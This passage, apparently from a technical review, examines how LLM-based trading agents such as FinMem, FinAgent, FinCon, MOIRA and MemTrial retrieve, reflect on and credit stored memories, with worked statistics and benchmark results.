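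A search by wording would find the earlier announcements, with similarity scores close to 1. Suppose it retrieves five of them and the shares moved by +2%, +1%, +3%, +2% and −1% on those days. The model's input would then show four gains out of five and an average move of +1.4%, just before a large loss. Retrieving ten cases would only add more from the calm period.

FinMem would probably avoid this mistake, but only because it usually deletes news within about four weeks. The US central bank normally decides on interest rates eight times a year, so the previous announcement would already be gone. It would also be gone in the calm period, when it was still a good guide.

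A search by market numbers has a better chance of finding similar cases. If the bank's shares have been falling for weeks, the software will find other periods of falling prices. But on the first day of trouble, the recent prices still look calm, so it will retrieve calm periods. It will find cases that match the new regime only once that regime fills enough of the period the numbers cover.

The reasoning that takes the model from a similar case to a forecast has several steps:

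1. Today resembles an earlier case in the features that the software compares.
2. Those features had something to do with the price move that followed.
3. The move was typical of such cases and not a fluke.
4. The link between the features and the price is the same now as it was then.
5. So the price will probably move as it did before.

For the bank, today does resemble the earlier announcements, and higher rates did lift the shares four times out of five. These memories are accurate but misleading because the regime has changed and the link between interest rates and the shares has reversed. The reversal doesn't lower the similarity score, which measures only how much today looks like the past, and a very close match may make the model more confident in the wrong forecast. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that profitable patterns in fast trading can reverse within minutes.

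In principle, the problem is that the software compared too few features, not that the link changed. If it had recorded how quickly depositors were leaving, the two situations would have looked different and the search would have passed over the old cases. One remedy is to include the regime in the comparison, as CLQT's memory does. But the software then has to identify the regime on the day, which is hardest when it has just changed. And if the regime is new, the store contains no good precedent.

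In that situation, it would be best for the search to return nothing. FinMem's top-K rule always returns K entries if the store has that many. META's cutoff allows an empty result, and the prompt tells the model to report when it finds nothing relevant. But the cutoff tests only resemblance, so all five of the bank's misleading precedents would pass.

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when testing four general-purpose memory systems on invented texts about people's habits and preferences. Some questions concerned a person about whom the system had stored nothing, so the correct answer was that it had no information. Retrieving more memories brought in more profiles of other people. The model that answered the questions sometimes replied that it did not remember the person, then answered from someone else's habits anyway.

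The same tests show how a memory can lose the condition that made it true. In one text, a character called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. If the system stores only that Sylas draws elaborate maps, it will later give the wrong answer about a day without a negotiation. In the harder version of this test, which put the condition and the behaviour in separate sentences, all four systems lost or distorted such details when they summarized. A trading agent makes the same error if it stores "rate rises lift this bank's shares" but drops "while depositors stay put".

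Using a stronger model to write the memories did not generally help. Storing the original text preserves the conditions, but Garg and colleagues found that it did worst on questions that required gathering several scattered facts.

### Checking whether the relationship still holds

MOIRA deals with changing relationships more directly, in pair trading, which depends on them. A pair trader picks two stocks whose prices usually move together. When a gap opens between them, the trader buys the cheaper one and sells borrowed shares of the more expensive one, expecting the gap to close. With $1,000 on each side, if the stock bought rises 3% and the stock sold rises 1%, the trader gains $30 and loses $10, for a profit of $20. If they fall by 2% and 4%, the profit is also $20. The market's direction matters little, but the trader can lose steadily if the relationship between the two companies has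 permanently changed.

Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MOIRA*, treat the choice of pair as a belief that can turn out to be wrong. Each day the model decides whether to buy the first stock and sell the second, do the reverse, or stay out. The software doesn't store raw news or search for similar days. It keeps three kinds of information:

- The results of the last three trading days. For each day, it records the action, what it earned, and what the two other actions would have earned.
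- A few general trading principles, which the model writes after reviewing a training period. They may not mention a particular stock or date.
- The current pair, with a label of healthy, warning or break for the state of its relationship.

The software accepts new principles only if the agent earns more when it trades the training period again with them, and then keeps them fixed during the test. This filters out some bad advice, but the training period in the main experiment was only 27 trading days and the principles came from those same days, so a principle that happened to suit that month would pass.

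A separate procedure checks the pair for six signs of deterioration. The software gives points for these signs and adds them up. A total of up to 3 is healthy, 4 is a warning and 5 or more is a break. The model also reads the past week's news for events that could separate the two companies, such as a takeover of one of them. The news can only worsen the label.

Every 23 trading days, the software checks whether any day since the last check was labeled "break." The model chooses another pair only if one was. The agent may therefore have to trade a broken pair for about a month, and it also replaces a pair that broke down for a single day and then recovered. In the main test of 75 trading days, the agent could change pairs at most three times.

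That test ran from 12 February to 30 May 2025 with ten US stocks. Giannouris and colleagues used 11 language models in 13 configurations and tested each configuration twice, once with positions of equal size and once with a hedge that sized them by how the two stocks had recently moved together. They ran each setting three times and report the median run. Most configurations earned more than a fixed position in one pair. They then removed parts of the system from two of them:

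| Version | GPT-4.1-mini, hedged: return | Maximum drawdown | GPT-5.4-mini, equal sizes: return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30.6% | 4.8% | 24.3% | 8.4% |
| Without the accepted principles | 23.4% | 10.4% | 2.7% | 19.2% |
| Without changes of pair | 2.8% | 21.8% | 15.4% | 7.3% |

Both parts raised returns for both models, and being able to drop a failing pair added nearly 28 points to GPT-4.1-mini's return. This is the most direct evidence that revising a belief can raise returns when a relationship changes, but it comes from a single 75-day window. The starting pair, the drug company BioMarin and Facebook's owner Meta Platforms, had no obvious business connection, although the prompt asked for one, so part of the benefit may have come from abandoning a poor first choice. GPT-4.1-mini's 30.6% return was also nearly the highest of any hedged configuration, so luck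 probably contributed to the gap.

A longer test ran from January 2025 to March 2026 with eight large technology companies. The principles came from 28 trading days and then stayed unchanged for 304. GPT-4.1-mini earned 16.2% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, down from 3.62 in the short test. GPT-5.4-mini earned 25.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, down from 2.79.

Giannouris and colleagues also adapted FinMem to pair trading, and it lost 5.4% with the hedge and 3.5% without it. In both versions, its return, Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown match those of a fixed bet on one side of the pair, to the precision reported, so it seems to have made the same trade every day for more than a year. MOIRA's advantage over it shows little about layered memory in general, because any agent that changed its position sensibly would also have beaten it.

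The cross-regime experiment by Giannouris and colleagues doesn't settle whether old lessons mislead in new markets, because they trained the principles afresh in June and July 2025 and then tested them in the rising market that followed. GPT-4.1-mini earned 8.39%, against 8.37% for a conventional machine-learning trader that never changed its pair, and GPT-5.4-mini earned 6.18% against 4.47%. A harder test would have applied the principles from early 2025 to the new market and compared them with the fresh ones.

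## Reflection: writing lessons from price moves

MOIRA's trading principles came from reflection. FinMem and FinAgent also reflect, as does FinCon, a later system in which several language models work as a team. These three differ in what the model reviews and in how easily later evidence can overturn what it writes.

Unlike a summary, a reflection adds a claim about cause and effect that its source does not contain. If a news story reports that Tesla has cut its prices in China, a summary might read "Tesla cuts prices in China", while a reflection might read "Price cuts are a sign of weak demand, so the shares tend to fall after them". Anyone can check the summary against the story, but only later prices can show whether the reflection is right. Ding and colleagues describe reflection in similar terms, as high-level insight built up gradually from raw memories and observations.

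Reflection also differs from training because it adds text to the external store without changing the model's weights. Some systems combine the two. SEP, which Ding and colleagues include in their survey, has a reflection module but also uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, with correct and incorrect predictions from market history.

Researchers use the word "reflection" loosely. In *Leveraging LLMs for Top-Down Sector Allocation in Automated Trading*, Quek, Vittori and colleagues (2025) use it for their agent's daily ranking of stocks. The ranking is a forecast based on economic data and the previous trading day's news, and it includes no conclusion about how earlier forecasts turned out.

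### FinMem: explaining first, deciding later

FinMem's training phase also leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead fills the memory store. For each day, the software labels the trade "Sell" if the next day's adjusted closing price is lower than that day's, and "Buy" if it is higher or unchanged. The model then explains the label using the retrieved entries.

The main training period ran from 17 August 2021 to 5 October 2022, about 285 trading days, so the model wrote roughly 285 explanations for each stock. Influential explanations can move to deeper layers and carry over into the test.

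The label is "Sell" whether the price falls by 0.1% or by 10%, and there is no neutral label for days when the price barely moves. Tesla's daily returns had a standard deviation of 4.4% in the test that followed, so a fall of 0.1% is almost certainly noise, but the model still has to explain it.

In the test phase, the prompt replaces the next day's price with the stock's return over the last M trading days, where M is a setting. Yu and colleagues call the daily step "immediate reflection" in both phases, although in training it produces only an explanation, while in the test it produces the decision, with reasons and entry IDs.

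The model adds an extended reflection to the deep layer each day. These reflections also look back over M days, so they overlap. If M is five, one lucky purchase can appear in five consecutive reflections, and the deep layer may then hold five favorable entries about the same trade. A model that retrieves several of them cannot easily detect that they describe a single event.

Yu and colleagues write that extended reflections compensate for the missing future price. The reflections may well help, but they contain different information. The training label shows what the price did after the news, while an extended reflection shows how the agent's recent trades went.

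### FinAgent: price moves and past trades

FinAgent separates the two kinds of looking back. Its low-level reflection concerns the market, and its high-level reflection concerns the agent's own trades.

For the low-level reflection, the model receives the day's news summaries, a price chart with technical indicators, and the price changes over short, medium and long periods before and after that day. In their published prompt, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to work out step by step how the news and the chart led to these price moves. The model writes up to 300 tokens for each period and a shorter search phrase, which the software later uses to retrieve the lesson. The prompt's name contains the words "with next", which suggests that there is another version for the test, when the next days' prices are still unknown.

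The wording presupposes that the news and the chart caused the move. Zhang and colleagues also tell the model that price movements should involve a shift in trend from past to future. If the price rose 2% last week and rises 2% next week, there is no shift to explain, but the instructions don't prompt the model to say so.

For the high-level reflection, the model receives a chart that marks each purchase and sale, a chart of cumulative returns, and the reasons it gave at the time. It labels every decision right or wrong, weighs the factors behind it, and suggests corrections, such as changing a past "Hold" to "Buy". It then summarizes the lessons for similar situations.

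This is closer to learning from experience, because the result of a trade depends on what the agent did. The standard for a right decision is weak, though, because it considers only whether the decision increased the return. A purchase with a 60% chance of gaining 2% and a 40% chance of losing 2% gains 0.4% on average, so a trader should keep making it, but in four cases out of ten the model will label it a mistake and propose a correction.

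Zhang and colleagues tested what each reflection adds by building the agent in stages. The table gives annualized returns from June to December 2023 for the stages before the last one, which adds trading rules.

| Asset | Buy and hold | News only | News and low-level reflection | News and both reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 13.0% | 12.7% | 21.3% | 33.8% |
| Amazon | 42.3% | 43.2% | 47.4% | 63.8% |
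| Google | 22.5% | 17.4% | 29.3% | 52.1% |
| Microsoft | 22.5% | 18.5% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Tesla | 37.4% | 39.3% | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| Ethereum | 29.3% | 26.0% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Both reflections raised the return on all six assets, which is better evidence than anything in the FinMem experiments. But each one also gives the agent new data. The low-level reflection adds the price chart and recent price changes, and the high-level one adds a record of the agent's own trades and returns. The model may have traded better because it saw this data, rather than because of the lessons it wrote. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues would have had to supply the same charts and records without the written lessons.

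The window is also short, and all six assets rose during it. On Google, Microsoft, Tesla and Ethereum, the version with news and low-level reflection had the same maximum drawdown as FinMem to four decimal places. The two agents probably held the same position through the largest decline, so how a model explains price moves may matter less than the designs suggest.

### FinCon: revising beliefs after profits and losses

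*FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws its lessons from comparing whole runs of trading. Seven of FinMem's nine authors worked on it. Its agents form a team modelled on an investment firm. Each analyst agent reads one kind of source, such as news, company reports or recordings of earnings calls. A manager agent reads their findings and makes every trading decision.

The team trades the same period, 3 January to 4 October 2022, four times. Each pass is called an episode. After each episode from the second onwards, the software revises the manager's written investment beliefs:

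1. It works out which of the last two episodes performed better.
2. A risk-control agent receives the sustained winning and losing trades from both episodes and summarizes the approach behind each, topic by topic.
3. The same agent compares the two summaries and writes why the better episode did better.
4. It rewrites the beliefs in the manager's prompt accordingly, and the manager passes the relevant parts to the analysts.

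Yu and colleagues call this conceptual verbal reinforcement and compare it to how training adjusts a model's weights. In ordinary training, a calculation gives the direction in which to change each weight, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the change. In FinCon, the written comparison serves as the direction, and the share of trading decisions that two episodes have in common serves as the learning rate. The analogy is loose because FinCon does not calculate how much changing a sentence would change the profit.

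The last set of beliefs about Google's shares included, roughly, the advice to sell promptly when momentum, the recent price trend, is negative and to buy when it is positive. It also advised putting immediate market signals ahead of even a strong quarterly report, but weighing the two more evenly in stable or rising markets to avoid selling too early. The emphasis on market signals sounds like a lesson from 2022, when technology shares were falling and good results often failed to stop the decline. The exception for stable or rising markets makes the advice sensible but hard to prove wrong.

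Between the first two episodes on Google, 47% of the trading decisions matched. The share rose to 71% and then to 82%. This shows that the agent was settling into a routine, but not that the routine was a good one. The three percentages correspond to 23, 35 and 40 out of 49, so the comparison probably covered only some of the roughly 190 trading days.

After training, the beliefs stay fixed and only a daily risk control continues. It prompts the manager to be cautious when the average of its worst 1% of daily results worsens. The manager also reflects on its trades after a losing day or when that average worsens. A lucky gain doesn't trigger a review, so the daily lessons come mostly from losses.

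Yu and colleagues tested FinCon with and without each of these parts from 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023. The figures are cumulative returns from the median of five runs. NIO is a Chinese electric car maker, and the portfolio's benchmark is an equal split among its three stocks.

| Traded | Complete FinCon | Without belief updates | Without daily risk control | Passive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
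| Google | 25.1% | −11.9% | −1.5% | 22.4% |
| NIO | 17.5% | 8.2% | −52.9% | −77.2% |
| Tesla, Microsoft and Pfizer | 113.8% | 28.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Belief updates helped in all three cases. Yu and colleagues conclude that they matter more than the daily risk control, but their figures support this only for Google. For NIO, removing the belief updates lowered performance by 9 points, and removing the risk control lowered it by 70. The portfolio's performance also fell more without the risk control than without the belief updates. The risk control combines a formula with an instruction to be careful, and it does not depend on a theory of why prices move.

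### Any move can be explained

All three systems prompt the model to explain something that has already happened. Language models are very good at this, even when the evidence is mixed. On most days, the news about a large company contains something encouraging and something worrying, so the model can justify either label. Suppose Tesla reports record deliveries and cuts its prices in the same week. The model can explain a "Buy" label by writing that strong deliveries outweighed the price cuts, or a "Sell" label by writing that the price cuts revealed weak demand. Both explanations are fluent and consistent with the entries, so the label alone determines which one the model writes.

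The memory store can also lack the real cause of a price move. FinMem collects news about the particular stock being traded. If that stock is Tesla and the whole market falls because of an interest rate decision, most of the retrieved entries will still be about Tesla, and the model will probably attribute the fall to something in them.

Such explanations can add up to a false rule. Suppose the price rises on 100 trading days and falls on another 100, and news of an analyst's downgrade appears on 60 of the rising days and 60 of the falling days, so it has no connection with the price. The model explains falls by citing bad news and rises by citing good news, so it cites the downgrade only on the falling days. The store then contains 60 lessons linking downgrades to falling prices and none linking them to rising prices. When a downgrade appears in the test phase, the retrieved lessons all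 point to "Sell", although the chance of a fall is 50%.

The error comes from reversing the question. During training, the model in effect starts from a price fall and looks for news that could be responsible. During the test, it starts from the news and must estimate how often the price falls. That estimate requires the days when the news appeared and the price rose, which the training explanations could leave out because the news did not explain the rise.

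Researchers could measure the problem by reversing the labels on a sample of days and asking the model to explain moves that never happened. If readers found those explanations as convincing as explanations of real moves, a convincing explanation would be no evidence of a real cause. None of the three papers includes this test. Yu and colleagues do acknowledge in the FinCon paper that unpredictable events in volatile markets can obscure why a decision turned out badly. A model can make the problem worse by inventing facts to support its explanation, but the problem remains even when every fact is correct.

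### Twenty worthless lessons

Keeping the lessons that have worked and dropping the rest helps less than it seems to when there are many lessons and few days to test them on.

Suppose the store contains 20 lessons, and each has predicted the direction of the price on 10 days. All of them are worthless, so every prediction has an even chance of being right. The chance that a particular lesson is right on 8 or more of its 10 days is

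$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{45+10+1}{1024} \approx 5.5\%.$$

That is small, but there are 20 lessons. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them is right 8 or more times is

$$1-(1-0.0547)^{20} \approx 68\%.$$

So a store with nothing useful in it has about a 68% chance of containing a lesson with a record of at least 80%. That lesson will look like the agent's best discovery, but it will be right only about half the time from then on. In practice, lessons about the same stock often make the same prediction, which lowers the 68% somewhat. But when these lessons succeed, several tend to succeed together and seem to confirm one another.

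FinMem's training phase produces about 285 explanations. If each contained one rule that was no better than a coin flip, and the software tried each rule on 10 days, about 16 of the rules would be right on 8 or more days by chance.

### Testing lessons on later dates

None of this makes explanation after the fact useless. A good hypothesis can come from anywhere, including a guess about yesterday's price, as long as a test can reject it. The best defence of reflection is therefore that a system can tie its lessons to real results and then test them on dates after the ones that produced them. (A lesson that draws on the next day's price also has to stay out of the prompt until that price is known.)

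Testing lessons again on later dates makes it much less likely that a worthless one is kept. If the software tries each of the 20 worthless lessons on 10 new days and again requires 8 right answers, the chance that any of them passes both tests is only about 6%. With 285 worthless lessons, that chance is about 57%, so an agent that writes a lesson every day needs a much stricter test than one that writes a few.

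FinMem meets this standard only in part. Its training explanations use real price moves, but the software stores each explanation without testing it. The agent does trade on later dates, so its returns test all its memories and instructions together. Yu and colleagues weakened this test by running FinMem with three attitudes to risk and reporting, for each stock, the one that earned the most during the test period. In the Tesla test from June to December 2022, the adaptive attitude earned 54.7%, the cautious one lost 12.5% and the bold one lost 19.4%, all with the same kind of memory and reflection. Picking the best of three after seeing the results is the same problem as picking the best of 20 lessons, on a smaller scale.

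Yu and colleagues also ran a longer test on Tesla. The agent trained for less than six months, then traded from February 2022 to April 2023. It had the highest cumulative return of the compared strategies only from the second half of December 2022, after about ten months of trading. A 14-month test is more informative than a six-month one, but this test covers only one stock.

FinAgent's high-level reflection is better tied to results because it is based on trades the agent actually made. Its test period also came after its training year, starting when that year ended on 1 June 2023. But the published workflow adds every reflection to the store as soon as the model writes it. A lesson that later fails stays there alongside the others, unless a newer reflection happens to contradict it and the software retrieves both.

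FinCon comes closest to the standard. Its beliefs depend on the difference between more and less profitable runs, and they stay fixed throughout an eight-month test on later dates. The comparison with and without belief updates therefore shows that the beliefs as a whole helped in that period, though in only three cases.

The training procedure is less reassuring because the model's answers vary from run to run. One episode may earn more than another by luck, and the risk-control agent will still write a reason for the difference. For Google, more than half of the compared decisions changed between the first two episodes, which makes it hard to tell which changes produced the profit. Replaying the same nine months four times also favours beliefs that suit those months. MOIRA's rule for accepting new principles is stricter, but it also relies on a test on past dates.

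A stricter system would test each lesson separately, which requires the lesson to specify what should happen, under which conditions and by when. "Sell when momentum over the past 20 days is negative" is specific enough to score once someone defines how long to stay out. FinCon's beliefs for Google also included advice that no price move could contradict: refine the use of momentum indicators, possibly by adjusting thresholds.

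Even a precise lesson takes a long time to test. Few lessons about daily prices will be right 80% of the time, and one that is right 55% of the time could be valuable. Over 10 days, such a lesson would be right 8 or more times only about 10% of the time, so the test above would reject about 90% of such lessons. To have an 80% chance of recognizing one, while accepting only 5% of worthless lessons, the software would need about 600 predictions, which would take almost two and a half years at one per trading day. Testing the lesson on many stocks at once would be faster, but stocks tend to move together, so 50 stocks on one day provide much less evidence than 50 separate days. By the time the software has enough evidence, the market regime in which the lesson worked may be over.

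## Credit: judging a memory by the trades that used it

Testing each lesson on its own predictions can take years, so most agents use a shortcut called outcome credit, which assigns a trade's result, good or bad, to the memory entries that were in the prompt. FinMem gives a 5-point bonus to entries behind a profitable trade. FinCon uses a coarser form, updating its beliefs by comparing whole runs of trading.

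Agents outside finance do the same. *RoMeRL* (2026) gives the usual rule for updating an entry's value, here slightly simplified:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

$Q$ is the entry's learned value, $r$ is the reward for the whole task, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the value. The software uses the same $r$ for every entry it retrieved. If a trade earns 3% with four entries in the prompt, all four values move towards 3, even if the model ignored one of the entries. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which describes a defense against planted memories, uses a similar rule and calls it a heuristic, since a success does not show that each item helped. *When to Forget* (2026) nevertheless proposes tracking how well each memory performs to help decide what an agent should forget.

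### What the lesson changed

A memory entry's contribution is the difference between a decision's result with the entry and its result without it. Contribution and outcome credit can have opposite signs. Suppose an agent with the lesson "Keep more cash when prices swing widely" manages a portfolio through one rising month and one falling month.

| | Market | Portfolio with the lesson | Portfolio without it | Outcome credit | Contribution |
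|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising month | +4% | +3.8% | +4.1% | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| Falling month | −5% | −4.6% | −5.0% | −4.6 | +0.4 |

The extra cash lowered the return by 0.3 percentage points in the rising month and raised it by 0.4 in the falling one. Outcome credit raises the lesson's score for the month when it hurt returns and lowers the score for the month when it helped.

Over both months, the portfolio loses 0.97% with the lesson and 1.10% without it, so the lesson helped. The update rule nevertheless scores it as harmful. With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a starting value of zero, the lesson's value rises to 0.38 after the first month and falls to −0.12 after the second. A lesson that changed nothing, but that the software happened to retrieve only in the rising month, would finish at 0.41.

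Agents often write themselves cautious lessons of this kind. In the *LiveMACE* tests, the stored rules were to limit drawdowns, wait for confirmation and avoid chasing rising prices. They protected money when markets were flat or falling, but limited gains when prices rose steadily. Outcome credit would strengthen such rules during a rally, when they cost money, and weaken them during a decline, when the agent needs them.

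### Eight drafts of one decision

An ordinary agent makes each decision once, so it has no data for the "without it" column. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a portfolio agent that collects this data. For each decision, the software retrieves the four memory entries most similar to the current market. The model then writes eight versions of the decision, called drafts, each with a different selection of those entries in the prompt.

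Trading suits this method unusually well because a small investor's orders barely move prices. Once the month is over, the software can calculate what every draft portfolio would have earned, even though it carried out only one.

Four entries allow 16 selections, from none to all four. MemTrial uses the eight that contain an even number of entries: none, each of the six possible pairs, and all four. Every entry is then in four drafts and absent from the other four. Its contribution is the difference between the two averages:

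$$c_j = \text{mean}\{U(S) : j \in S\} - \text{mean}\{U(S) : j \notin S\}$$

Here $S$ is a selection of entries and $U(S)$ is the utility of the draft that used it. Utility is the return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk:

$$U = r - \frac{\gamma}{2} V$$

$V$ is the variance of the portfolio's daily returns multiplied by the number of days held, and $\gamma$ is the investor's aversion to risk (10 for a conservative investor, 5 for a balanced one, 2 for an aggressive one). If a portfolio returns 2% over 20 days with a daily volatility of 1%, the balanced investor's penalty is 0.5 percentage points and the utility is 1.5%.

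Wu and colleagues report one such experiment in full. On 1 September 2022, the agent divided money among equities, bonds, commodities, real estate and cash. It retrieved four lessons, dated August 2016, May 2017, April 2018 and October 2019. Markets then fell, and every draft lost money.

| Lessons in the prompt | Utility over the next 20 trading days |
|---|---|
| None | −5.43% |
| 2016 and 2017 | −5.29% |
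| 2016 and 2018 | −5.05% |
| 2016 and 2019 | −4.81% |
| 2017 and 2018 | −5.29% |
| 2017 and 2019 | −4.64% |
| 2018 and 2019 | −3.89% |
| All four | −4.81% |

The four drafts with the 2019 lesson averaged −4.54% and the four without it −5.27%, so the lesson contributed +0.73 points. Outcome credit would have scored it −4.54, even though it reduced the loss. The lesson was to favor assets with strong momentum. By September 2022 every risky asset class had been falling for months, and the drafts that used the lesson held 35% to 40% in cash, against 20% to 30% for the others.

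The design also shows how the two measures are related. If $\bar{U}$ is the average utility of the eight drafts, then

$$\text{outcome credit}_j = \bar{U} + \frac{c_j}{2}$$

For the 2019 lesson, this is −4.90 + 0.36 = −4.54. On a single date, $\bar{U}$ is the same for all four lessons, so their credits would rank them correctly. Across dates, $\bar{U}$ rises and falls with the market by several points, while contributions are usually a few tenths of a point. An agent that writes a single draft cannot rank the lessons even within one date, because they all receive the same result.

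### Why the design uses subsets

Removing one entry at a time from the full prompt would take only five drafts, but it can miss the value of memories that overlap. *MemCredit* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks on websites, points out that when two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one may change nothing. Suppose a decision earns 1% with neither entry and 2% with one or both. Removing either one alone leaves the return at 2%, so both look worthless, but deleting both would lower it to 1%. Across all four combinations, the return averages 2% with a given entry and 1.5% without it, so each entry contributes half a percentage point. This matters for FinMem, where several reflections can describe the same lucky trade.

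The difference averaged over all 16 selections is the entry's Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1964 in an analysis of weighted voting. MemTrial estimates this value from half of the selections, so the estimate for one entry also includes any effect that appears only when the other three act together. On the two benchmarks where Wu and colleagues generated all 16 drafts, this mixing added 13% to 17% to the noise variance of a contribution, a modest increase given that the design halves the number of model calls.

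Even an exact Banzhaf value applies only to the decision it was computed for. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) defines a memory's usefulness as the change in reward from adding it, given the task, the rest of the prompt and the memory's position in it. A lesson about falling markets may contribute a lot when the prompt's three other entries are optimistic, but nothing when they already advise caution.

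### Combining noisy measurements

The model's answers vary from one call to the next, so a contribution from a single date is mostly noise. On one of the benchmarks, the retrieved entries had a detectable effect in only two to four of 56 months, about as often as chance would produce. MemTrial therefore combines measurements across dates. It first subtracts the average contribution of the four entries on each date, which leaves how each did relative to the others. In the simpler of its two models, the estimated value of an entry is then

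$$\hat{v} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}\; m$$

where $m$ is the entry's average contribution over $n$ dates, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise on one date, and $\tau^2$ is how much the true values differ between entries. The fraction pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and true values differ by about 0.1. An entry with an average of +0.4 after one date gets a value of only 0.015. After 25 dates with the same average, it gets 0.2.

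MemTrial's other model also uses the entries' content, drawing on lessons with similar embeddings to estimate a lesson's value. It can therefore estimate the value of a new lesson before the agent has used it. The software runs both models and adopts whichever has better predicted later contributions.

### The trust test and the fallback

A value learned from past dates may not hold on the next one, so MemTrial tests its values before using them. Ahead of each decision, the software predicts the values of the four retrieved entries using earlier dates only. When the outcome arrives, it calculates $\rho$, the correlation between the four predictions and the four measured contributions. After at least ten such scores, it computes

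$$t = \frac{\bar{\rho}}{s_\rho / \sqrt{n}}$$

from their average $\bar{\rho}$, their standard deviation $s_\rho$ and their number $n$. If scores this good would arise less than 5% of the time with worthless values, the test passes. The software then carries out the draft whose entries have the highest total predicted value, provided that the total is positive.

Otherwise it uses a blend:

$$x = q\,x_{1/N} + (1-q)\,\bar{x}$$

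Here $x_{1/N}$ is the equal-weight portfolio, adjusted to the investor's limits on risky assets, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the eight drafts. The weight $q$ starts at 0.9 and moves towards the value that would have done best so far, slowly at first and more freely as evidence accumulates. If the 1/N portfolio has 20% in equities and the average draft has 10%, the first blend would hold 19% in equities.

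Equal weights are a sensible fallback because they are hard to beat. In *Optimal versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested 14 methods of calculating weights from past returns on seven datasets, and none consistently beat equal weights. They estimated that the standard approach would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

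In two example decisions from 2022, the test made the wrong choice. In one of three independent runs, it passed on 1 April, with a 4.5% probability that the scores were luck. All eight drafts had put 35% into equities, which then fell 8.1%, and the chosen draft lost 5.48% against 3.83% for 1/N. On 1 September, the probability was 5.8% and the test failed, so the software used the fallback, which lost 5.91%. The draft it would otherwise have chosen lost 3.89%. Two dates prove little, but the average over many decisions on this benchmark was not encouraging either.

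### Results on real markets

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of real prices. PortBench has 99 assets and monthly decisions over 20 test months in 2023 and 2024. They ran it with its original prompt, which includes prices for only eight of the assets, and with one that includes all 99. Their version of InvestorBench has four stocks and cash, with 149 daily decisions between October 2020 and May 2021. ClassAlloc, which they built from PortBench's prices, covers five asset classes over 71 months up to March 2026. Their main model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025.

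They first compared the two measures on these benchmarks. The correlations below compare rankings of the entries by two quantities, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Outcome credit and the 1/N result | Contribution and the 1/N result | Outcome credit and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, all prices | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| PortBench, original prompt | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
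| InvestorBench | 0.95 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| ClassAlloc | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Outcome credit therefore records how the market did when the software retrieved an entry, and almost nothing about the entry itself. The correlation with 1/N is high partly because these agents can only hold assets, not bet against them. FinMem can profit from a falling stock, so its credits would track the market less closely. But an entry that didn't change FinMem's decision would still be eligible for a bonus whenever the trade made money.

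The next table gives the average utility of several agents. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The four learning agents are FinMem, MemRL, Reflexion and ExpeL. MemRL uses an update rule like the one above, and ExpeL turns past successes and failures into general insights.

| | PortBench, all prices (% a month) | PortBench, original prompt (% a month) | InvestorBench (basis points a day) | ClassAlloc (% a month) |
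|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N portfolio | 2.02 | 2.02 | 10.45 | 0.623 |
| Same model without memory | 1.60 | 1.07 | 8.43 | 0.657 |
| FinMem | 1.63 | 1.26 | 8.47 | 0.594 |
| Best of the four learning agents | 1.63 | 1.26 | 8.93 | 0.633 |
| MemTrial | 1.98 | 2.01 | 10.40 | 0.613 |

On PortBench and InvestorBench, the best learning agent fell 15% to 38% short of 1/N, while MemTrial stayed within 2.2% of it. Wu and colleagues repeated the InvestorBench experiment with seven other models and three other settings for the randomness of the model's answers. Each time, MemTrial beat every other agent built on a language model, and none of those agents beat 1/N.

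The same model without any memory trailed 1/N by 19% to 47%, so these gaps do not show that outcome credit causes the losses. On InvestorBench, the model's portfolios earned about the same as 1/N before costs, but they changed so much from day to day that trading cost 1.0 to 2.5 basis points a day, compared with 0.1 for 1/N. On PortBench with all prices, lower returns, higher costs and more risk each explained part of the gap.

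The PortBench result also depends on a single month. In November 2024, the benchmark's cryptocurrencies rose 129%. The 1/N portfolio held 10% in them for the balanced investor, while the agents held between 0% and 7%. Without that month, an agent that read the four most similar entries earned 1.50% a month on the version with all prices, slightly more than 1/N and MemTrial, which both earned 1.46%. None of the PortBench differences is statistically significant across the test months.

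The comparison is informative about rules for scoring memories, but much less so about FinMem as Yu and colleagues designed it. On PortBench, Wu and colleagues ran FinMem's own memory module, but it received no feedback after July 2019, before the first decision, so its bonuses could not reflect the agent's trades. The module could not run on the other benchmarks, so they re-implemented its scoring rule. That version had no layers. It ranked one common pool by the usual three-part score and put the best four entries in the prompt. They treated MemRL in much the same way, replaced ExpeL with a simple voting rule on PortBench, and re-implemented the rules of all four agents for the test with planted entries.

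### Entries of known quality

Nobody knows the true value of a real lesson, so Wu and colleagues also built PlantedMem, a test in which the values are known. It combines real prices with portfolios that GPT-4.1-mini had produced earlier. Each simulated world contains 12 entries, of which three are useful, six neutral and three misleading. Each entry moves part of the portfolio into one asset class. A useful entry has a 70% chance of pointing to the class that will do best over the next 20 trading days, and otherwise points to a class chosen at random. A misleading entry has the same chance of pointing to the worst class. The software retrieves entries based on whether equities have recently been rising, as a real agent would if it searched for similar conditions.

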